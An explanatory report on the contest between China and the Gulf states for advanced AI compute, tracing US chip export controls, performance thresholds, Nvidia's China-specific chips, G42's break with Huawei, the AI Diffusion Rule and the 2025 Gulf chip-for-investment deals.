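# China, the Gulf States and the Competition for AGI: Chips, Capital and Safety Coordination

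## Who is competing, for what, and why chips matter

China and the Arab monarchies of the Gulf are both trying to secure advanced artificial intelligence, and both want American-designed chips whose export the US government controls. Among the Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have gone furthest. Chinese companies build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The Gulf states train some models too, but they mostly finance and host the hardware that runs other people's models. The two sides also do business with each other. The Chinese company Huawei opened a data centre in Riyadh in 2023, and an Abu Dhabi state fund bought into the Chinese developer MiniMax in January 2026.

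### What the prize is

A working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but researchers disagree about how to make this more precise. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once tied the term to systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard from psychology, under which an AGI must match the range and skill of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of a score. The paper states that this score does not measure economic value. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.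 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Governments can ignore most of the debate over how to define AGI, because they care about industrial and military use. The earliest definition listed in *Stop treating 'AGI'*, from Gubrud in 1997, describes systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. When Washington first restricted AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave China's military modernisation as a reason. An early lead in AI might also widen by itself, because AI systems now write much of the code behind new AI systems. Nobody knows how strong that effect will be, but a government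 that takes it seriously has reason not to wait.

The Gulf states' motives are more domestic. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes states that want to depend less on oil and foreign labour; migrants fill between 78% (Oman) and 99% (Qatar) of private-sector jobs. Saudi Arabia's national AI company aims to process 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, an infrastructure goal that a country could reach without building an AGI. "Competition for AGI" therefore describes the Chinese developers better than the Gulf states, which are competing largely to host and part-own computing infrastructure.

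### Why compute is the scarce input

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on the number and speed of the chips, how they are connected, and their power supply. Other ingredients of AI spread easily because researchers publish their methods and change employers, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Chips spread less easily because only a handful of factories make them, and each chip can be in only one place at a time.

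Developers need compute both to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. A country with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments, support more companies and let each model work longer on a problem. Alexander reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, or roughly 15 gigawatts (GW) of power draw. That leaves about 5 GW for all other countries, including China. Such estimates vary a good deal depending on what counts as AI compute.

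The supply of an AI chip runs through several stages, and a country can get stuck at any of them.

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design chips and have other companies make them. Huawei designs the Ascend series in China. The next step, fabricating the silicon itself, is the tightest bottleneck. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading chips, while the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the Ascends with older tools and in much smaller numbers. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that China's output of AI chips would be 1–4% of American output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. IFP was warning against chip sales to China, and the 2026 figure is a forecast, but even a large error would not close the gap.

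Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia's H100 has five such stacks. The H200 has the same processor with six better stacks, which alone makes it markedly better at inference. This memory is a separate bottleneck for China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on it in December 2024.

The final stage is the data centre, where thousands of chips work as one machine. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. Cooling takes more electricity in the Gulf. By the figures Alexander cites, data centres there draw about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, against a world average of 1.54. For those 100,000 chips, that means about 126 megawatts instead of 108, though cheap power offsets some of the extra cost. Building 1 gigawatt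 of capacity costs $10–20 billion or more.

### How American rules measure a chip

US export rules need a number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary one. They use total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, so that 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed printed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

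For the H100, NVIDIA's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the rule does not count it. Without sparsity the values are half, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes, which leaves 1,979 trillion. Then

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The same chip does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result for both. The limit uses this product so that a manufacturer cannot get under it by quoting speed at a different precision.

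The main threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, and the H100 is at 3.3 times that limit. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance per unit of silicon area. IFP's statement that the H100 and H200 exceed the limits almost tenfold is consistent with the lower threshold.

TPP is an incomplete measure of computing capability. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they share a processor, but the H200 is better for running models. TPP also describes only one chip, while what a developer can do depends on how many chips it has and how well they are connected.

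### Licences, country groups and end-use controls

An export licence is permission for a given shipment or buyer, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses it. For AI chips, the applicant must submit a purchase order and state the total TPP of the shipment, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Applicants normally lose under a "presumption of denial" and win under a "presumption of approval", while case-by-case review leaves the decision to officials' discretion. Changing the standard can therefore matter as much as changing the rule itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved certain chips for China from presumed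 denial to case-by-case review.

US export rules place destinations in country groups, which determine how strictly each is treated. Group D:5 holds the states under a US arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 gets the most favourable treatment, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. The UAE moved into A:5 in July 2026, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for AI chips there, except for government agencies and companies that BIS has approved. BIS also looks at where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in the Gulf needs a licence just as its parent would in Shanghai. BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026, after what Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License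 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* calls industry confusion.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supercomputer, "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* require a licence when an exporter knows that a component will go into a Chinese supercomputer or a Chinese plant for advanced chips. This requirement can apply even to items that would otherwise need no licence. End-use controls also apply in addition to the other rules, so BIS's approval of a buyer in the UAE does not override them.

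All of these tools apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that change hands, so they are poorly suited to cases where someone rents time on a chip that doesn't move.

### The companies and the funds

In China, DeepSeek is a Hangzhou developer known for capable open-weight models, and Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, runs a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, builds its own models and needs large amounts of compute to serve them. Huawei, originally a telecoms equipment maker, now designs the Ascend chips and sells cloud services, so it supplies the other four and competes with Nvidia.

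G42 is Abu Dhabi's central AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, a brother of the emirate's ruler, formed it in 2018. It develops models and applications, invests in data centres, and has a cloud and computing arm called Core42. When AI became too expensive for G42 to fund alone, it joined with Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), to set up MGX, an AI investor aiming for a $100 billion portfolio. Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which launched in May 2025 and belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain (Chavez, *U.S. AI Statecraft*, 2025). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, buys stakes in AI companies and launched its own infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025.

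The two sides bring nearly opposite things to the contest.

| | China | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A large workforce, mostly home-grown | UAE and Saudi Arabia together: 1.1% of the world's AI workforce |
| Developers | Several at or close to the frontier | National and regional-language models |
| Chips | Own industry, with low output of advanced chips | No industry; dependent on imports |
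| Power | Over 210 GW of solar added in the first half of 2025 | Cheap gas and solar, quick to build; high cooling needs |
| Capital | Large technology groups and state subsidies | Sovereign wealth funds with over $5 trillion |
| Decisions | State plans carried out by many competing firms | A few rulers who can commit quickly |

The Gulf entries on talent and fast decisions need some qualification. Alexander counts talent among the region's strengths because 1.1% is well above the two countries' share of world population and skilled migrants keep arriving. That is fair as a measure of progress, but the number of people is still small, and the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a Gulf build-out on American technology, lists technical talent among the things the region has yet to acquire. Alexander also warns that the few royals and officials who can decide quickly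 can put money into unproductive projects or reverse policy overnight.

### Rivals, partners and bargaining chips

China and the Gulf states are rivals for American chips. US rules are meant to keep the best chips from China but let the Gulf have them on conditions. The two also compete for supply, because Nvidia's older chips, which Washington has considered selling to China, use much of the same memory and factory capacity as the newer ones meant for the United States and its partners. IFP points out that when supply is tight, making more of the older chips means making fewer of the newer ones.

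China and the Gulf states are also business partners. China has models and equipment to sell, the Gulf has money to invest and sites to offer, and neither has had to work exclusively with the other.

Washington and Beijing also compete for ties with the Gulf states. American officials have used access to chips to draw Gulf companies away from Chinese suppliers, and Chavez lists replacing Chinese technology as one of the main aims of the 2025 deals. G42 removed Huawei hardware from its data centres and sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. Gulf governments bargain too, using their good relations with Beijing as leverage.

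Washington's influence over the Gulf states depends on how good the Chinese alternative is. A few years earlier, it had pressed them to keep Huawei out of their 5G phone networks, and even made this a condition for selling F-35 fighter jets to the UAE. Several kept buying from Huawei anyway. Alexander thinks they did so because Chinese 5G equipment was cheaper and about as good, whereas in AI the American lead was clear. If he is right, American influence over Gulf AI will shrink as Huawei's chips improve and China learns to make them in large numbers.

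The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) have no common AI policy. The Middle East Institute wants them to build national capacity first and then link it in a shared network, but Alexander (2026) saw no sign of such a project. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each have a national champion and may compete for the same chips and customers. The US deals with each state separately, and its July 2026 rule changed only the UAE's status. Kuwait has resources much like its neighbours' but had no national AI strategy until 2024.

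## 2017 to January 2025: national AI plans and the first American chip controls

The national plans behind this competition date from 2017 to 2020, before language models were widely known outside research. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, the date given in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). According to China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the plan called for China's AI technology and applications to keep pace with the world's most advanced by 2020, for a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and for Chinese theory, technology and applications to lead the world by 2030. The government also wanted a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030, and closer links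 between civilian and military AI work.

The UAE launched its first AI strategy in October 2017 and, in the same month, made Omar Al Olama, then 27, minister of state for artificial intelligence, a post that no other country had. The strategy dealt mostly with public services such as transport, health, water and education. In 2019 the UAE produced a fuller version, which aimed to put the country among the world's leaders in AI by 2031, and Abu Dhabi founded a graduate university for AI. Saudi Arabia created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by royal order in August 2019. Its first task was to bring together the state's scattered data. SDAIA's national strategy, which followed in October 2020, aimed to place the country among the top 15 in AI by 2030, with 20,000 specialists and about $20 billion of investment.

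AGI does not appear in any of these headline goals. That fits the Gulf plans, which aimed for better administration and an income after oil. The omission is less meaningful for China, because a country that led the world in AI theory would presumably be well placed to build AGI if anyone could. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used the term in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when it called for attention to both developing general AI and preventing its risks.

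From 2018 the UAE also had an AI company, G42, that could sign contracts, buy hardware and take stakes in foreign companies. Many of its early partners were Chinese.

### Chinese technology in the Gulf by 2023

By 2023 Huawei had been selling telecoms equipment in the Gulf for about two decades. Etisalat and du in the UAE, and STC and Zain in Saudi Arabia, built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment. Chinese companies later began offering cloud services in the region too. Alibaba opened a data centre in Dubai in 2016 and started a cloud company in Riyadh with STC in 2022. Huawei promised to spend $400 million over five years on its Saudi cloud business, which opened in September 2023.

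Saudi agencies wanted Chinese expertise as well. In October 2020 SDAIA signed an agreement with Huawei to train Saudi engineers and another with Alibaba to develop smart-city systems. When Xi Jinping visited Riyadh in December 2022, the Saudi government and Huawei signed a memorandum on cloud computing and data centres.

None of this gave the Gulf states the compute to train a frontier model, so they turned to Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that KAUST, a Saudi university, was buying at least 3,000 H100s and that the UAE had secured thousands of Nvidia chips. American officials were uneasy about having Chinese and American suppliers in the same data centre. A Chinese partner with an account on the machines, or an engineer with maintenance access, could use the chips without smuggling them.

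Their main concern was G42. In 2020 the company opened a Covid testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with BGI, a Chinese genetics company, and ran trials of a vaccine from Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned company. G42 had Huawei hardware in its data centres, and its investment fund bought a stake in ByteDance reportedly worth more than $100 million. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies saw G42 as a possible channel for American technology to reach Chinese companies and the Chinese government. G42 denied wrongdoing.

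### October 2022: speed and connection

BIS issued the first general controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. In the Federal Register, it cited China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, the last goal of the 2017 plan. It also listed the uses it feared: faster military decisions, autonomous weapons, calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. In BIS's view, China's policy of military-civil fusion added to the risk because exporters could no longer tell civilian buyers from military ones.

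Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods exported from the United States would have missed most of them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made item if the item, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is a direct product of certain American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip meets one of these tests because chip factories everywhere depend on American tools.

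A chip fell under the new control if it met two conditions at once:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all connections;
- its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The product in the second condition is essentially what BIS later named TPP. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip from 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its product is 624 × 8 = 4,992. It connects to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, so it barely met both conditions. BIS had evidently set the thresholds to cover the A100, and the newer H100 was far above them.

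The chip control took effect on 21 October and covered only China. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. When asked later why it had not given industry more time, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key manufacturing equipment.

In the same rule, BIS restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips unless they had a licence. It also extended the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, which names foreign buyers who need special permission. These measures also affected the Gulf because they slowed Huawei, the only Chinese company that might have offered Gulf buyers a substitute for Nvidia.

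### How Nvidia's China chips stayed under the limits

The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to avoid only one of them. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the full processing speed of an H100 but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Nvidia could sell both to Chinese customers without a licence.

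Connection speed matters because a large model is trained on thousands of chips at once, and each chip has to exchange its results with the others. If the exchange is slow, expensive processors sit idle. But programmers can reduce the loss by dividing the work differently or by letting the chips calculate while data is still arriving. A year later BIS acknowledged that chips outside its controls could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

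The rule that BIS published in October 2023, effective 17 November, therefore dropped connection speed altogether. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however it was connected. To stop companies from buying larger numbers of smaller chips instead, BIS added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres,

where the area covers only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.04. If Nvidia had made a chip half that size with the same design, its TPP would have been 2,496, well under 4,800, but the density would still have been 6.04 and the chip would still have needed a licence.

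BIS put somewhat weaker data-centre chips in a lower tier. These had either a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92. A seller could ship these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, if BIS did not object.

The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, stayed within all of these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 below the threshold in the lower tier's first test, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold in the second. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and chip areas.

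| Chip | TPP | Connection (GB/s) | Density | Sale to China, 2022 rule | Sale to China, 2023 rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence (by its figures; not yet on sale) | No licence |

Nvidia had to cut performance much more for the H20 than it had for the A800. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes it a poor chip for training. It compares better with the H100 at running finished models, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. BIS had closed the loophole in its rule for training but left a fairly wide one for inference, at a time when most of the policy debate was still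 about training.

The control treated gaming hardware separately, exempting any graphics card not designed or marketed for data centres if its TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded that limit, at about 5,285, so the company made a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D, at about 4,700.

### October 2023: the licence requirement reaches the Gulf

The 2023 rule was also the first general chip rule to cover the Gulf states. Washington had already begun requiring licences case by case. In August 2023 Nvidia told investors that it now needed them to sell the A100 and H100 to some customers outside China, including some in the Middle East.

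BIS extended the licence requirement for AI chips beyond China and Macau to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that also belong to the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The requirement covered all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council because they were in D:4, a group of countries that the United States monitors over concerns about the spread of missile technology.

BIS said it was acting against diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers whom the rules exclude. It wanted to close channels through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. It had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. To cover the subsidiaries, the new rule based the licence requirement on the location of a buyer's headquarters, even for sales within a country closely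 allied with the United States. Chinese-owned buyers could expect a refusal. BIS only asked cloud companies and others what rules might work for renting computing power in data centres.

The licence requirement gave Washington a say over each large order, even though Gulf buyers who were not Chinese had a presumption of approval. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials were holding up big shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. Even when approval was likely, waiting for a licence could disrupt plans for a data centre with a fixed opening date.

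### G42 changes sides

G42 had begun to distance itself from China before then. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. By February 2024 he was saying that it had also sold its Chinese investments. According to press reports, Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over the fund that had held them. If so, Abu Dhabi's ruling circle still had some of its money in China after G42 cut its own ties.

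Pressure from Congress continued in January 2024, when the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, which would have cut it off from American chips.

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies promised $1 billion for a fund to train and support developers.

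As part of the deal, Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement after consulting the US and UAE governments. It bound G42 to rules on security, checking customers and keeping American technology from unauthorised users. The companies did not publish the text. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London and seek financial penalties if G42 broke its promises. He also said a later phase might include exporting advanced chips and model weights to the UAE, which would need the US government's approval.

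This was an unusual way to enforce export policy. BIS can cut off a buyer that breaks the terms of a licence, but the assurance agreement left much of the day-to-day supervision to Microsoft, which owned part of G42 and wanted its business. But because Microsoft would be running the systems, it could notice things that a government inspector would miss on a yearly visit. Members of Congress, including Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that they had seen too little of the agreement to judge it.

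Microsoft later said that the licences it obtained under President Biden let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. That is about 107 million TPP, the same as about 6,800 H100s. This capacity was useful for a cloud region but small compared with the clusters that frontier developers were building at home.

### Aschenbrenner's argument and the Huawei reply

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. He thought it plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher, which was roughly what he meant by AGI. After that, he expected AI to speed up its own development and become decisive for military power within a few years. He projected that the largest training clusters would grow from about 100 megawatts in 2024 to 1 gigawatt around 2026 and 10 gigawatts around 2028. He wanted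 developers to end their talks with Gulf governments about sites and funding for such clusters.

Aschenbrenner argued that a government with AGI clusters on its territory could steal the weights much more easily than a hacker abroad, because its agents could get physical access to the machines. It could also seize the machines and run the stolen model on them. A credible threat to do either might be enough for it to demand a share of the technology or a voice in how others use it. He compared this with the dependence on Middle Eastern oil that the United States had come to regret in the 1970s.

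He also argued that nobody needed the Gulf's energy. By his estimate, gas from the Marcellus and Utica shale fields in the eastern United States alone could generate nearly 150 gigawatts. The obstacles were permits, regulation and companies' climate promises, all of which he thought should give way.

People who favoured deals like Microsoft's replied that the Gulf states had the money, energy and intention to build data centres at home with or without American companies. If those companies refused to supply them, they argued, Huawei would, and Chinese cloud services and influence would come with the hardware. Supplying American chips would at least let Washington attach conditions. BIS's 2023 summary of comments on the first chip rule had already included a similar warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American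 suppliers.

Given the facts in mid-2024, the reply overstated what Huawei could supply. Its Ascend 910B was roughly in the A100's class, but there were not enough of them. Reuters had reported in February that Huawei was slowing production of its own top phones to free capacity for Ascend chips, and that too many of the chips were defective. Huawei could not have delivered a cluster of 100,000 chips to Abu Dhabi under those conditions. When G42 had to choose, it gave up Huawei, and it would probably not have done so if Huawei could have met its needs.

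The reply was stronger over the long term, though. If Huawei's Ascend chips became as competitive as its 5G equipment, a Gulf state that Washington had turned away in 2024 would have strong reason to buy them. G42 had also shown that conditions on chip exports could change a buyer's behavior, since it removed Chinese hardware in the hope of getting American chips.

Aschenbrenner's warning about theft had better support. In May 2024 the research organisation RAND had published a study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It concluded that developers could not yet protect them against the most capable states. But that finding applies to data centres in Virginia too. Several states could already attack from a distance, and storing weights in the Gulf would have added another capable potential thief, the host government, which had legal authority over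 the site.

Seizure was harder to judge because nobody had tried it. Chips need spare parts and software updates, so a government that took over a cluster would probably end up with depreciating machines and no American supplier. An operator with some warning could also delete the model weights. Seizure might still look worthwhile if the model on the machines were AGI and the next few months mattered more than the next ten years. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on when people expect AGI. Someone who expects it within three years will give up a lot of Gulf business to keep control of one cluster. If AGI is decades away, the same data centre is an ordinary commercial asset, and losing the customer to Huawei is the bigger danger.

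Neither side paid much attention to the difference between training a frontier model in the Gulf and running one there for ordinary customers. A host country could steal the weights in either case, but it would gain leverage over the next model only if training took place there. The Biden administration's last chip rule relied heavily on this distinction.

### December 2024: memory

But BIS first addressed a gap in its controls on China. The earlier rules covered processors but not high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei could pair foreign memory with its own processors. Korean manufacturers made most of this memory, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it in 2024 because they expected a ban.

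The controls of 2 December 2024 applied to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS noted that every high-bandwidth stack then in production exceeded that limit. Sales to China and the other D:5 countries required a licence, as did sales to companies headquartered in them, wherever those companies operated. The Gulf states' own companies could still buy the memory freely.

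The controls did not apply separately to memory already mounted beside a processor, so whether the chip was restricted depended on the processor's own rating. A Chinese company could therefore still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei could not buy the same memory for an Ascend. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List on the same day, most of them in the Chinese chip industry.

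### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), a week before President Biden left office. Exporters had previously needed licences to send AI chips to certain countries. The rule extended this requirement to the whole world and set out who was exempt and who could expect to receive a licence.

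Lawyers soon sorted countries into three tiers, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* does. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, which could receive chips with few restrictions. China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau were in tier 3 and could expect refusals, as before. Everyone else was in tier 2, which grouped the six Gulf monarchies with Israel, India, Poland and Switzerland.

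Each tier 2 country had a limit on the compute it could import, but the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes several ways to avoid or exceed it. The last column below divides each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Route for a tier 2 country | Limit | H100s |
|---|---|---:|
| Small orders without a licence, per company | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, for the whole country | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
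| Ordinary licences, after assurances between governments | up to 1.58 billion TPP | 99,800 |
| A local company with BIS approval for its data centres | 5.064 billion TPP by 2027 | 319,900 |
| An American cloud company with BIS approval | 7% of its own AI compute in any one country | depends on the company |

The ordinary limit was low for a country with the UAE's plans. The 49,900 H100s it allowed would together draw about 35 megawatts, or 63 with the Gulf's usual overhead for cooling. The limit allowed fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the UAE could have imported about 22,000 of them over three years. BIS would refuse further applications once the country reached the limit.

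A local company that BIS approved as a National Validated End User could get more than six times the national limit, and its chips did not count against that limit. This was the obvious route for G42, but the conditions were strict. The company had to be free of ties to Chinese military and intelligence bodies, and it could not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced network equipment. It had to disclose joint ventures with Chinese firms and almost any Chinese shareholding. Its data centres had to meet a demanding American government security standard, with an outside audit every year, and it had to report its chip count to BIS every six months. The two governments also had to agree on an arrangement, which either could end. G42 had already taken some of these steps in 2023 and 2024, so its break with Huawei would have helped it qualify.

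The rule limited American cloud companies by share of their own compute. They had to keep at least half in the United States and could put no more than a quarter outside tier 1, with at most 7% in any one tier 2 country. Microsoft could have built fairly large facilities in Abu Dhabi, but it could not have moved the centre of its AI work there.

The rule also controlled model weights, which BIS had never done before. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than almost any model had used by then. Applicants from outside tier 1 could expect a refusal. Published weights were exempt. BIS would also exempt a closed model if its developer had used less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Chinese developers that publish their models, such as DeepSeek, could therefore help to raise the threshold for the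 American control.

The logic of the foreign direct product rule also applied to models trained outside the United States. If G42 had used Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi to train a model above the threshold, it would have needed an American licence before sending the weights to another country.

An approved data centre in tier 2 could not train a model of that size without BIS's permission. It could fine-tune one, meaning train it further, using up to 25% of the original training compute. The weights could be stored in a tier 2 country only if a tier 1 company owned or operated the building and met the security requirements, which included procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. Selling access to a finished model and renting out chips to run one remained legal.

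These terms are close to a compromise between the two sides of the June 2024 argument. BIS shared Aschenbrenner's fears about training, theft and seizure, and it kept the most capable weights with companies from allied countries. It also accepted the other side's view that the Gulf states should have American chips in quantity if they kept Chinese suppliers out. The Gulf governments still had reason to dislike the result, because it made them permanent customers for frontier models and left the training to others.

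The compromise was never tried in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, and a year for some of the security requirements. The first deadline was 15 May 2025, and by then BIS had announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

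## May 2025 to early 2026: American chips in return for Gulf investment

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, as President Trump began a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. His administration preferred deals with individual countries to limits on whole groups of them. Under these deals, a Gulf state would get American chips and invest in the United States in return.

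Talks with the UAE had started two months earlier, when Sheikh Tahnoon, the country's national security adviser and G42's chairman, visited Washington. After he met Trump, the UAE committed to investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025). *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that Tahnoon also pressed for easier access to Nvidia chips during the visit, and that the pledge helped his case.

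### The May announcements

Saudi Arabia launched Humain on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived. *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025) describes a single company that would take over the kingdom's scattered data-centre projects, buy hardware, sell cloud services and offer a large Arabic language model. Nvidia agreed to supply "several hundred thousand" chips over five years for up to 500 megawatts of Humain data centres, starting with 18,000 GB300s, its newest model. Amazon's cloud business and Humain said they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in a separate "AI Zone". As Chavez points out, Amazon would run the cloud there, whereas Humain would own and operate the Nvidia machines itself.

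On 13 May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) set out the Saudi side of the exchange. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, planned to put $20 billion into AI data centres and energy in the United States. DataVolt and five American companies, including Google and Oracle, would invest another $80 billion in technology across both countries.

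The largest project was an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts and an area of 10 square miles. Trump and the UAE's president attended its unveiling on 15 May. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, American companies would help to operate it, and its computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so a data centre there can serve users across much of Asia and Africa with little delay.

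A week later, six companies announced the campus's first big project, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE after OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States. According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and the American software company Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply GB300s, and Cisco would provide networking and security. The release is less specific about the role of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026.

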